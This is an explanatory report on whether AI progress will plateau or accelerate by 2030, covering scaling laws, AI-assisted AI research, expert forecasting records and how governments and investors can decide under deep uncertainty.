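# Acting on unlikely, high-impact AI scenarios when the future of scaling is uncertain

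## What could make AI progress stall or accelerate, and which decisions depend on it

Artificial intelligence has improved largely through scaling, in which developers build each new generation of systems with larger models, more data and more computing power. Since 2024, scaling has also meant giving models more computing power to use when they answer. Nobody knows how long scaling will keep producing improvements. Progress could plateau, with the most capable systems barely improving for years. It could also accelerate well past its recent trend, most plausibly because AI does a growing part of the research behind the next generation of AI. Governments, companies and investors have to write rules and commit money before they know which will happen.

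A government may have to decide whether to create emergency powers over AI, such as the authority to halt a training run or withdraw a model, and hire staff who can judge when to use them. Passing the law and hiring the staff takes time, so the work has to start before anyone can show that the powers are needed. If progress accelerates and the powers do not exist, officials will have to draft them during the emergency. If progress stalls, the country pays for an agency with little to do and keeps broad powers that a later minister may use for other purposes.

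A firm deciding whether to borrow for a data centre has nearly the opposite worry. It would have to repay the loan on fixed dates whatever happens to AI. If customers want ever more computing power, the data centre pays for itself, but if a plateau comes first, the firm may owe money on chips that it cannot rent out at the price it counted on. Waiting is also risky, since a rival may take the grid connection and the chips. The two decisions are linked, because a government that uses emergency powers to stop training runs may ruin the firm.

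### What a scaling law predicts

A language model learns by guessing the next word in a vast body of text, and its prediction error, or loss, measures how badly it guesses on text it has not seen. Researchers found that this error falls along a smooth curve as developers add compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned). They call such curves scaling laws. For compute alone, a common form is a power law:

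L(C) = a·C^(−b) + c

L is the prediction error and C is the training compute. The constant c is the error that remains however much compute is used, because human text is not fully predictable. The size of the error that scaling can remove depends on a, and b sets how quickly that error shrinks as compute grows. In practice b is small, so reducing the error takes large increases in compute. If b were 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would cut the removable error by only 11 percent, and halving it would take 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

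Developers have kept up with such demands for longer than one might expect. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026), an OECD working paper, reports that the compute behind the leading models has more than quadrupled every year since 2010. Quadrupling every year for ten years multiplies compute by about a million.

But the scaling law describes prediction error averaged over all the words in a text, most of them easy, while the usefulness of an answer may depend on a few hard ones. Small errors also compound over long tasks. Suppose that a job has 100 steps and that one mistake ruins it (again, the figures are only an illustration). A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will finish about three such jobs in 100,000. At 99 percent it finishes 37 in 100, and at 99.9 percent it finishes 90 in 100. Steady underlying improvement can therefore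 look like no progress for years and then like a breakthrough. The formula also doesn't guarantee that the curve will hold outside the range in which people measured it. Hobbs and colleagues describe scaling laws as trends in past data, "not immutable rules".

Benchmark scores are closer to what customers want, but they have a similar weakness. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, tried six models on its own staff's work, including the two at the top of its capabilities index. None met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

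A flattening loss curve would not by itself prove that AI capabilities had plateaued, because they can also improve in ways the formula above does not cover. Since 2024, developers have relied on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reasoning that reaches a correct answer, and on letting models reason for longer before they reply.

### Expected value, tail scenarios and deep uncertainty

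The standard tool for choosing between uncertain prospects is expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that the data centre earns $4 billion if demand for compute keeps growing and loses $8 billion if a plateau comes first. With a 30 percent chance of a plateau, the expected value is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 8, or $0.4 billion, so the firm should build. With a 35 percent chance, the expected value is a loss of $0.2 billion, so the firm should not build. A change of five percentage points reverses the decision, and few people who follow AI would claim to know the odds that precisely.

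A tail scenario, named after the thin ends of a probability curve, is an outcome that people judge unlikely but that would have very large consequences. Such a scenario can outweigh all the others even after each is weighted by its probability. For example, a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 10, twice that of an even chance of losing 10. For the firm, an obvious candidate is a plateau in the year after it signs the loan, and for the government, it is AI progress accelerating faster than it can update its laws.

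This arithmetic requires probabilities. A fire insurer can estimate them from the frequency of past fires, and its competitors would get similar figures. Economists call this risk. AI progress looks much more like deep uncertainty, where the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes. There is only one history to learn from, and experts who have studied the same charts extrapolate them differently. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, warns that when growth is exponential or faster, the margins of error widen so quickly that a median forecast may be of little use for decisions. For example, a quantity that grows tenfold a year is 100,000 times larger after five years. At fivefold a year it is about 3,000 times larger, so a planner who cannot tell which rate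 is right could be off by a factor of 32.

### Four trajectories to 2030

Hobbs and colleagues interviewed experts, collected trends and described four trajectories for AI progress, all of which they consider plausible. They chose not to give probabilities.

| Trajectory | The most capable AI systems in 2030 | What could bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Much like those of 2025: quick at tasks that take a person hours, but in need of detailed prompting and review | Current methods reach basic limits, investment collapses, or policy stops development |
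| Progress slows | Handle well-defined tasks of hours or days, with people setting the task and checking important steps | Methods mature, the easy discoveries are gone, and returns disappoint investors |
| Progress continues | Complete many professional computer tasks that take a person a month, with high autonomy inside set bounds | Larger training runs keep paying off, or new algorithms matter as much as those of the past decade |
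| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at most or all cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals on their own | Larger runs, algorithmic breakthroughs and AI's own contribution to AI research combine |

Historical comparisons help make the slower paths for AI progress believable. Passenger aircraft got much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots, because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. Antibiotic discovery was rapid from the 1940s to the 1960s and slowed once the existing methods had found the easy compounds. Extending the trend from the middle of either boom would have greatly overestimated later progress.

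The paper came out in February 2026, but its evidence ends in October 2025, and it is more out of date than that four-month gap suggests. It measures progress partly by the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete at least half the time, based on how long they take a human expert. In its stalled trajectory, that length is still four hours for software engineering in 2030. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, has published estimates on a similar scale. As reported by the newsletter Understanding AI, they were about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, six hours for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. On software at least, AI had therefore passed the stalled trajectory's 2030 level before the paper appeared. Progress could still plateau, but it would do so from a higher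 level than that trajectory assumes.

AI could keep getting cheaper to run even if the best models stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and more efficient algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. A government worried about misuse could therefore see the danger grow for years after capability levelled off, because more people could afford to run the best models. This assumes that hardware and algorithms keep improving while capability does not, which fits some causes of a plateau better than others.

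### Routes to a plateau

**Data, power and chips.** Frontier training runs have drawn about 2.3 times more power each year since 2011, according to Hobbs and colleagues, and no electricity grid grows nearly that fast. Even so, the estimate they rely on allows for training runs with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, by 2030. Power would start to limit training runs at about that date, and other constraints would do so at a similar time or later. Local objections can slow progress sooner, as when worries about water held up a data-centre project in Chile. Data seems the easiest of these limits to overcome, since models can generate and check their own training material, although AI-written text may be making the web a worse source of training data.

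Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, that the quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year while chip supply grew at this slower rate, their share of the world's capacity would grow 1.6-fold a year, or about tenfold in five years. That cannot last, so either chip production will speed up again or the growth of training runs will fall towards 2.5-fold a year, which would slow scaling without stopping it.

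**Diminishing returns.** Scaling may continue but yield smaller gains, as the power law implies. Each of OpenAI's GPT generations took about a hundred times the compute of the one before. Better algorithms have partly offset this. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Nobody knows whether the best ideas are already in use. Some researchers argue that today's models mostly memorise and interpolate, in which case more compute will not improve them beyond a certain point. Others have found models forming abstract concepts and combining them, which pure memorisation does not easily explain.

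Reinforcement learning faces a similar problem. While it uses a small share of a developer's compute, the developer can multiply that share many times over with little increase in total compute. Once the share is large, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, forecast on this basis that growth in the length of tasks AI can complete would slow in 2026 or 2027. That length was then growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Broad capability measures from November 2026 show no such slowdown, though the forecast runs through 2027.

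**Loss of finance.** AI progress could stall because funding runs out, which would not show that the technology had reached its limits. The cost of the compute for a frontier training run rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024, and Hobbs and colleagues cite a projection that the five biggest-spending American companies would spend $736 billion on capital projects over 2025 and 2026. Investors provide this money in advance because they expect future returns, so a loss of confidence would be enough to stop it. Revenue has kept them willing to invest. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the time of writing. Companies use revenue to buy compute and build better models, which bring in more revenue. A funding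 collapse looks less likely while revenue grows faster than the past trend in training costs, but a few quarters of disappointing sales would reverse this cycle.

**Progress could slow by choice or by law.** On November 30, 2026, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, said it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (the work of making a model behave as people intend). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants the industry to slow down. He also wants laws that block the training or release of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. *Anthropic CEO delays model training,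 urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that training will now begin in January at the earliest and that OpenAI has echoed the call for guardrails.

A six-week pause at one company is nowhere near a plateau. A plateau by choice would require every leading developer to hold back for years, under an agreement or law that also covered rivals abroad. The episode does show that a company can choose to slow down without losing finance. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Policy can also stall development by accident, for instance through decisions about energy and water made without AI in mind.

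The cause of a plateau matters as much to the two decision-makers as the plateau itself. The firm's data centre may stay busy running existing models if the law stops only new training, but it may stand empty if lenders and investors withdraw. A technical ceiling would reduce the government's need for emergency powers, whereas only a government with such powers could order a legal halt.

### The route to acceleration

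Genewein and colleagues break the growth in AI's resources into three factors. Each year, hardware provides about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms need about a third as much compute as the year before for the same result. Multiplied together, these come to 11.25, which they round down to tenfold annual growth in "effective compute". Until recently, human researchers supplied nearly all the ideas behind the algorithmic factor. If AI supplies them too, each improvement in AI speeds up the research that leads to the next one.

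A loop of this sort can change the shape of growth as well as its speed. In exponential growth, a quantity x grows at a rate proportional to its size, dx/dt = kx, and the doubling time stays the same. If the rate rises with the square of the quantity, dx/dt = kx², growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, and the solution x(t) = x₀/(1 − kx₀t) reaches infinity at the finite time 1/(kx₀). In any real process, frictions bend the curve into an S shape well before that, and the practical dispute is over how soon they set in.

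The two most discussed frictions in AI research are the need for compute to test ideas and the growing difficulty of finding new ones. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) includes both in estimating how much AI must be helping researchers, given the observation that capabilities are advancing twice as fast as before. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in its study of Anthropic and did not see the confidential version. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally to growth and only the algorithms have sped up, they must now improve three times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast; Cotra uses a range of two to three. In a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour, so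 a two- to threefold faster pace takes four to nine times the labour. Because the easy ideas are found first, sustaining that pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times in all.

That figure is close to the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. The agreement is suggestive, but such self-reports have often been unreliable. Hobbs and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20 percent, though the developers believed the tools had sped them up. Other trials, with a broader mix of programmers, found gains of 26 and 30 percent. All of these trials tested much weaker tools than those of late 2026.

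The same calculations can support a cautious reading. If it takes a tenfold gain in labour to double the pace, experimental compute and the growing scarcity of ideas are already holding progress back a great deal, and anything that restricts chips would also restrict the loop. Developers can also deliberately slow the loop. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company is introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones.

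### Where things stood in December 2026

Three pieces of evidence from November 2026 bear on whether AI progress is stalling or accelerating. One is a score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, scored 174, above both the previous high of 169 and what the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. Bogaart and colleagues call the jump notable but say it is "just one data point".

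However, it follows a faster trend that was already visible in the spring. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the models before them. The fourth measure, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three that sped up draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on work that is harder to check may well have been slower.

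The most direct evidence on how AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, growth in training compute does not explain the change, and AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up. The team found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

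METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for that gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check part of the argument. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities most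 relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI speeding up AI progress. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that the company had already crossed it.

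The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, revised its expectations mainly because of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, they all now expect that at some point in 2027 a leading company would rather lose its human researchers than its automated ones. Their argument has all the weaknesses of METR's estimate, and it extends a trend that is about a year old. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

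A plateau in capability looks less likely than it did in late 2025. The technical limits that Hobbs and colleagues listed did not hold back progress in 2026, and the best models improved faster than before. This is good evidence about the next year, but weaker evidence about 2029 or 2030, when the power shortage is expected, and hardly any evidence about a halt caused by finance or policy. If anything, alarming results may make a deliberate slowdown more likely. Lifland and colleagues respond to their own forecast by calling for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development.

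### Who decides which scenario is the tail

Whether a scenario counts as unlikely depends on who is judging it and when, and the AI Futures Project's updates show how fast that judgment can change. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had barely moved. At that point, even the boldest version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, gave less than a 4 percent chance that progress would be running at 1.7 times its old pace or more by November. Three months later, the same forecasters, who are some of the most bullish in the field, concluded that progress had reached that pace.

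For them, a plateau from technical causes is now unlikely. A reader who gives more weight to the 1.4 figure for all developers, or to the models that fell short at Epoch AI's office work, can still reasonably consider a runaway acceleration unlikely. The firm with the loan has reason to care about a plateau it thinks improbable, because it could not repay the loan if one occurred. A government that used the OECD's evidence from October 2025 to sort its scenarios into likely and unlikely would have had good reason to revise that sorting by December 2026.

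## How well experts have forecast AI's surprises

To judge how likely AI progress is to plateau or accelerate, officials and lenders usually ask experts. Since 2022, researchers have collected numerical forecasts of AI progress from several groups and compared them with what happened. The forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, though they have overestimated progress in some other technologies and occasionally in AI as well.

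### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) took part in four stages of forecasting and debate. The organisers rewarded participants for forecasting accurately and for writing arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and some concerned outcomes as far ahead as 2100. Forecasting closed on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

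By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities participants had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
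| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

When a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 10 percent chance happen about one time in ten. All four of these events happened, but they were not independent, because they all resulted from better language models. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied about 3 chances in 100,000 of seeing all four, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. Because they shared a cause, the results were closer to one large surprise than four, and a single surprise is weak evidence that anyone was badly calibrated.

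Forecasters in the same tournament made the opposite error on climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year; the median superforecast was too high by a factor of 32, and the median expert forecast by a factor of 60.

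Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did on both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Specialists may expect faster change in their own field. If so, insight explains less of the AI experts' better accuracy than it appears to. Across all the resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Experts and superforecasters were both far more accurate than a sample of the educated public.

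Individual participants did not, however, beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. There was weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" rule and none that it beat trend extrapolation. Taking the median also does not remove errors that nearly all participants share, as they did on the AI benchmarks.

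The organisers also hoped to learn whose long-run warnings deserve more trust, so they compared each participant's short-run accuracy with that person's estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were close to zero. A minister therefore cannot settle a dispute about catastrophe by siding with the forecasters who were most accurate in the short run. The next group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent and experts at 9 percent.

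### Slow, moderate or rapid

The institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to avoid waiting years for each lesson. It regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of the panel's forecasts were far below those of AI company heads. The experts also disagreed widely with each other. This disagreement accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

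In the first survey, panel members considered three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. The institute initially reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of the rapid scenario and a 28 percent chance of the slow one. Critics then pointed out that the institute had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how probable each scenario was.

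The share of the panel that a member expects to choose "rapid" can differ a good deal from her own probability of rapid progress. Suppose, with invented figures, that she sees a 20 percent chance of rapid progress. If it comes, she expects 90 percent of the panel to recognise it. If it does not, she expects 15 percent to choose "rapid" anyway, because people judge such things differently. Her average estimate of the share is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15, or 30 percent. She answers 30 percent because LEAP scores this question by squared error, which makes the average her best answer. Under absolute error, her best answer would be 15 percent, the share she thinks most likely. A colleague who is sure that the panel will split 30 to 70 whatever happens would also answer 30 percent.

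The researchers had a good reason for the unusual wording, because in 2030 people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes. Still, at least one respondent admitted answering as if the question were about probability, and he was probably not the only one. The institute has corrected *Introducing LEAP*, which now reports that the average expert expects 23 percent of panel members to choose "rapid".

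For anyone worried about a plateau, the choice of scenarios is a bigger problem than the wording. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Panel members had no option for less progress, so one who expected AI to stay at its 2025 level had to choose "slow", as did one who expected steady gains. The 28 percent therefore includes whatever weight the experts gave to a plateau, but nobody can tell how much that was. One of the researchers has said the question was not meant to cover extreme possibilities. Panel members also disagreed about the starting point, since some thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

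These labels have since become more important. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts give a global catastrophe a much higher probability if progress is rapid than if it is slow. Calculating an overall risk from these conditional figures requires a probability for each scenario, which the 2025 answers do not provide.

### How LEAP's forecasts have aged

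Some of the panel's forecasts were out of date almost immediately. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

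A reader noted that the score, which seemed to show four years of progress in a few weeks, came from a set of only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. The experts underestimated GPT-5.2 by about three problems.

Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert saw a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem (Live Science, "Why would you ruin your career?", September 2026). The experts were strictly right, since they thought this more likely than not, but they probably did not expect it in the first of the 15 years their forecast covered.

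By spring 2026, the panel had raised its expectations slightly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers from mid-2025 with answers from April and May 2026. Both times, members rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of those who answered both times stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15 percent moved up and 11 percent moved down by more than that.

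In the same survey, the institute avoided its earlier mistake by asking for the probability that, before 2100, a majority of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Its definition requires an AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert's answer was 80 percent. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one in four chance that it comes by 2039. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 and 20 percent by 2039.

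### Forecasting METR's time horizon

LEAP members also forecast METR's time horizon, a measure of task length, but at 80 percent success instead of 50. In April 2026, the longest horizon at that level was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

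The median expert forecast growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months, which means doubling about every seven months. That was METR's original estimate of the long-run trend, so the forecast in effect extended it. But the trend had already become steeper, and doubling every four months would have given more than six hours by December.

The experts' longer-term forecast was more cautious still, with even odds that AI would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight in 2030 takes only one and a quarter doublings in three to four years. That is close to a plateau on this measure, though few of the experts would have called it one. The median superforecaster expected eight hours in 2028.

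METR has since had trouble measuring the best models. In May, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks they can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

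If the work-week figure is for 50 percent success, as METR's headline figures usually are, the 80 percent horizon must be shorter. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent, a ratio of about five and a half. At that ratio, a 40-hour horizon would shrink to about seven hours at 80 percent. Even at a ratio of ten, it would be four hours, which is longer than any of the three groups' medians for the end of 2026.

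Ajeya Cotra made a bolder forecast, but it was also too low at first. In January 2026, the longest 50 percent horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours by December. She guessed 24, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40. The next month, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours. The November horizon of about a work week is at the upper end of her January range and well below her March guess. She may have corrected too far, though the comparison is loose because METR has since changed its tasks.

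AI time horizons can grow steadily while ability grows unevenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

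The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, though a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The check did not test whether METR hired stronger people to time the harder tasks, in which case the doubling time could be wrong too.

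Progress has been slower where a computer cannot check the answer. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step up on verifiable tasks but thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

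Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is very large in practice. He compares data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from the models' scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. At 80 percent success, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He is criticizing an extrapolation of METR's results, not the measurements themselves, and company work differs from benchmark tasks in many ways besides length. But if he is roughly right, a firm could predict METR's chart perfectly and still badly overestimate how much work its customers will give to AI.

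### What forecasters expected of 2025

A survey of predictions for 2025 allows a direct comparison of benchmarks and real-world effects. AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, collected forecasts from 421 people, and Epoch AI analysed them with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

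| Question | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts' score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
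| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts look more impressive than they were when compared with the scores at the survey's opening, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was running. That raised the best FrontierMath score to 24 percent and the best SWE-Bench score to 71.7 percent. After the announcement, the FrontierMath forecasts went from too low to too high. The median was about 30 percent below the eventual result before o3 and about 10 percent above it afterwards. Epoch AI's own analyst had thought 75 percent a reasonable forecast. Like Cotra's revision, this overshoot is a reason for some caution about the much shorter timelines that forecasters adopted in November 2026, just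 after another burst of progress.

The respondents expected more of AI than almost anyone, yet revenue came in at almost twice their median forecast. This was partly because the forecasts started from an out-of-date figure. The three companies' true annualised revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, which is still below the actual result.

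Respondents forecast dangerous capabilities less accurately than most of the benchmarks. The median respondent gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Respondents correctly expected increases in the ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy, giving them 60 and 65 percent chances.

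About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought were 80 percent likely to contain the answer. Averaged over the seven questions in the table, 77 percent of these ranges did, which is good calibration overall. But the share varied widely by question. It was 87 percent for SWE-Bench and only 58 percent for revenue. When forecasters missed, they tended to miss together, so a decision that depends on revenue was riskier than the average suggests.

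Forecasters who expected transformative AI by 2030 predicted benchmark results slightly less accurately than the rest, though the difference could easily be chance. As in the 2022 tournament, accuracy over a year was little evidence of whose longer-term view was right.

### Predictions that progress was about to stop

In November 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The next month, OpenAI announced o3, whose gains came largely from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

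Sutskever may have been partly right. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that by August 2025 developers had completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, and none had produced a very large jump. Yet the doubling time of METR's horizon had fallen from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025. Making training runs bigger had apparently brought diminishing returns, but overall progress sped up because developers had found another way to use compute.

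Greenblatt wrote that progress in 2025 had disappointed him. He had seen reasonably good arguments that it would be very fast, perhaps reaching an eight-hour horizon at 50 percent success by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR first measured a horizon above eight hours in February 2026, about half a year later than those arguments suggested.

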